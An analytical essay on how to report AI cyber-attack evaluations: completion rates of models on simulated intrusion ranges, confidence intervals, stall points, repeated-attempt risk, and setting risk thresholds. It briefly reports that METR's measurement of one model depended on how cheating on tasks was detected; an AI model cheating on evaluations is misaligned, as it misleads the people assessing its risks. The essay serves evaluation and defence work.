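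The zero for Opus 4.6 follows from UK AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder first reported 2 completions in 10. UK AISI's May post then gave 3 without mentioning the earlier figure. One more completion makes little difference to an interval this wide, but readers can't tell whether UK AISI ran more tests or rescored the old ones.

Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, mostly because of its three completed runs. Its other seven runs averaged less than two steps more than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's unfinished runs also averaged about 15 steps, so there may be an obstacle around the middle of the chain that was hard for all three models. But widely spread runs could produce the same averages, with some stopping at step 5 and others at step 28.

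UK AISI's newest range results, from December, are for the harder Zero Energy network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate.

### Where the failures fall

One way to interpret these results is to compare them with a chain in which every step has the same pass rate, p. A run finishes with probability p³², and the average number of steps is

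p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

If every step were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would pass each step 96.3% of the time and average about 18 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview finished 30% of its runs but averaged 22 steps. A model that finished 10% would pass each step 93.1% of the time and average about 12 steps, but Kimi K3, with that completion rate, averaged 17. Both models therefore seem to have failed later in the chain than they would have if the steps were equally hard.

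Luck could explain much of this. A model that passed each step 96.9% of the time would complete 37% of its runs and average 20 steps. Ten runs of such a model could easily produce Mythos Preview's 3 completions and average of 22 steps. For Kimi K3, a 95% pass rate at each step would give a 19% completion rate and an average of 15 steps, also close to what the institutes observed.

Even if the pattern is real, the later steps may not need more skill. Runs use up tokens on the earlier steps first, so a token limit tends to cause late failures. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so the limit probably caused some of its failures.

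### Ten attempts

An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At 30% per attempt, it is 97%.

The 65% estimate is imprecise because Kimi K3's one completion in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. The chance of at least one success in ten more attempts could therefore be as low as 2% or higher than 99%.

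Low success rates matter more when a model is cheap to run. UK AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. If DeepSeek's true completion rate were 1%, a hundred runs would cost about $119 and have a 63% chance of including at least one success.

Attempts on real networks may not be independent. A failed attack can alert the defenders, who may then remove the weakness it exploited. Networks also differ in how vulnerable they are. If a model always succeeds against one company in ten and never against the others, repeating the attack on the same company won't change the result, but an attacker who tries ten randomly chosen companies has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one. The report should therefore state whether its estimate for repeated attempts is for ten tries at one network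 or one try at each of ten.

### What to put in the report

Two very different models can have the same average and the same completion rate. In this invented example, both average 17 steps and finish one run in ten.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Where the other nine runs stopped | 6 after step 15, 3 after step 16 | 5 after step 8, 2 after step 24, 2 after step 25 |
| First difficult step | Step 16: 4 of 10 passed (95% interval 12–74%) | Step 9: 5 of 10 passed (19–81%) |
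| Next difficult step | Step 17: 1 of 4 passed (1–81%) | Step 25: 3 of 5 passed (15–95%) |
| Last difficult step | None | Step 26: 1 of 3 passed (1–91%) |

Model X has trouble with two adjacent steps, while Model Y has trouble in two separate parts of the chain. The intervals are very wide, especially at the later steps, so the evaluator should run more tests there before relying heavily on the pass rates.

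Many reports instead show the range from the worst run to the best. This range tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average tends to narrow. In UK AISI's April chart, three of the older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that. If the results followed a bell curve with a constant spread, the range would shrink by about a third at that point because there were fewer runs.

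The best run can also attract too much attention. Constantin's article leads with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution to Zero Energy, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median solution took almost three times as long and cost $168. A report should include both, because the best run shows what is possible and the median is useful for planning.

A useful report would include at least the following.

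| Item | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | The number of completed runs, the total number of runs and a 95% interval |
| Stall points | How many runs stopped after each milestone, and why each run ended |
| Conditional pass rates | How many runs reached each milestone, how many passed it, and an interval |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, turns and time, and whether runs were still progressing when they hit them |
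| Elicitation | The agent software, tools, prompts and any help during the run |
| Model | The exact version, the test dates and whether safeguards were on |
| Evidence for the order | Which milestones the scenario forces into sequence, and which had a chance to appear out of order |
| Scoring decisions | How the evaluator treated refusals, faults, unintended routes and cheating |
| Independence | Who ran the tests, and who could change or block publication |

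In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu and colleagues set a budget of 150 execution steps for web tasks, 500 for tasks inside a network, and two hours for each task. They report success rates as Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a Pass@3 of 50% corresponds to only 21% per attempt. A reader who compared the 50% with another benchmark's single-attempt score would overestimate the model.

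METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the last two rows matter. METR found that its measurement of the model's ability at software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In such cases, the evaluator should publish the result under each reasonable rule for handling cheating. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Readers need to know this, even though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

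### Setting a risk threshold

Evaluators can report a model's position without stating which position is dangerous. Exam boards have a similar problem when they choose a pass mark, and often ask a panel of experts to set it. In the *bookmark method*, which American test developers introduced in the 1990s, the panel receives a booklet of questions in order of difficulty. The panellists imagine a student who only just deserves to pass, and place a bookmark where that student would no longer have a good chance, usually two-thirds, of answering correctly. The pass mark is the ability at which a student has that chance on the last question before the bookmark.

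For an attack test, the panel would imagine the least capable AI model that would significantly increase an attacker's power to do harm. The booklet would have to list the milestones in order of difficulty, as measured in runs started from checkpoints. If it listed them in attack order, panellists might place their bookmark by how late a step comes in the attack, regardless of how easy the later steps are.

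Suppose a chain has five milestones, and the panel places its bookmark after the fourth, which has a difficulty of 1.2. In the Rasch model, a two-thirds chance of passing requires an ability 0.7 units above the difficulty, so the threshold is 1.9. The table compares how a model at that threshold and a weaker one would do.

| Milestone | Difficulty | Pass rate at ability 1.9 | Pass rate at ability 0.4 |
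|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 97% | 87% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 82% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 67% | 31% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 35% | 11% |
| Whole chain | | 17% | 1% |

A model exactly at the panel's threshold would finish 17% of its attempts and would have an 84% chance of finishing at least once in ten. Those rates are probably too high for a threshold meant to mark where the risk begins. The two-thirds rule makes sense for an exam, which a student usually sits once, but an attacker can keep trying. If the panel instead accepted a completion rate of at most 1%, the threshold would fall to an ability of about 0.4.

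It therefore seems better to ask the panel what completion rate is acceptable, for how many attempts and against what kind of target. The evaluator can then use the sequential model to work out the corresponding ability. Bookmarks could still help set an earlier warning line, such as the ability at which a model begins to pass the hardest milestones from checkpoint starts.

Panellists may also find the task unfamiliar, because nobody has the experience with barely dangerous AI models that teachers have with students who barely passed. They may disagree with the measured order, since a step that is hard for people can be easy for a model. In education, panels usually vote over several rounds and discuss their disagreements in between. An evaluator should publish the spread of the final votes, because a threshold on which experts differ by two units of ability is not very informative.

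### From a range to a real attack

A threshold on a milestone scale applies only to the conditions of the test. OpenAI's highest cyber risk level, Critical, comes closer to describing real harm. A model can reach it by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It can also reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Partial progress toward either doesn't count. Even a perfect score on The Last Ones wouldn't meet the definition, because its network is weakly defended and has a planned route.

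Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If they had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, only 19% of attacks would get through unnoticed. A model that finishes 70% of its runs in an undefended range would then succeed about 14% of the time. But if a range doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, noisy behaviour there doesn't show that the model would be noisy against a real company.

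Human help, by contrast, raises the completion rate. In the five-milestone example, a model with an ability of 0.4 finishes 1% of its attempts. If a person supplied the fifth milestone, the rate would rise to almost 10%. A safety argument based on a model working alone therefore doesn't cover a skilled attacker who uses it for part of the job. Evaluators could estimate this risk by supplying one milestone at a time and recalculating the completion rate.

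Results on real targets can differ from results in ranges in ways that are hard to predict. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but failed most of Irregular's challenges on real systems. It did, however, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The failures limit what one can conclude from Zero Energy, but they don't show that the model is safe, because an attacker can choose easier targets.

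### Early warning and false alarms

The main argument for measuring partial progress is that it gives some warning before a model can finish an attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Its successors completed such attacks on Zero Energy within months. The partial progress correctly suggested that complete attacks were getting closer, but it didn't show how close. UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

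The choice of measure can also change how much time defenders seem to have. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, closest to the average of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. But Kimi K3 also finished once, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish. One lucky run could account for the difference between the five-month and three-month gaps. If it doesn't, a defender who relies on the average would overestimate the time they have by about two months.

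An average can be falsely reassuring when a model usually fails at one hard step but could complete the steps after it. Suppose a model always passes the first 16 steps, passes step 17 in only 2% of runs, and always finishes when it does. It averages 16.3 steps. If its successor passes step 17 in 60% of runs and otherwise performs the same, the average rises to 25.6 and the completion rate rises from 2% to 60%. Starting runs of the first model from a checkpoint after step 17 would have shown that it could already complete the remaining steps.

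False alarms are likely when a score rises because of easy milestones, such as the ExploitBench flags that mostly require reading the patch. A model might reach step 28 of a chain and still be far from finishing if the last steps need a skill it lacks. If developers delay a release or restrict access every time an average rises, they will give up a lot for little benefit and may start to ignore the warnings.

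The amount of evidence required should depend on what the developer would do in response. Delaying a release for months needs stronger evidence than running more tests. A first completion in ten runs is a good reason to do twenty more. If the true completion rate is 10%, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty will finish, compared with 18% if the true rate is 1%. The twenty runs would cost about $1,700, based on UK AISI's estimate of $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6.
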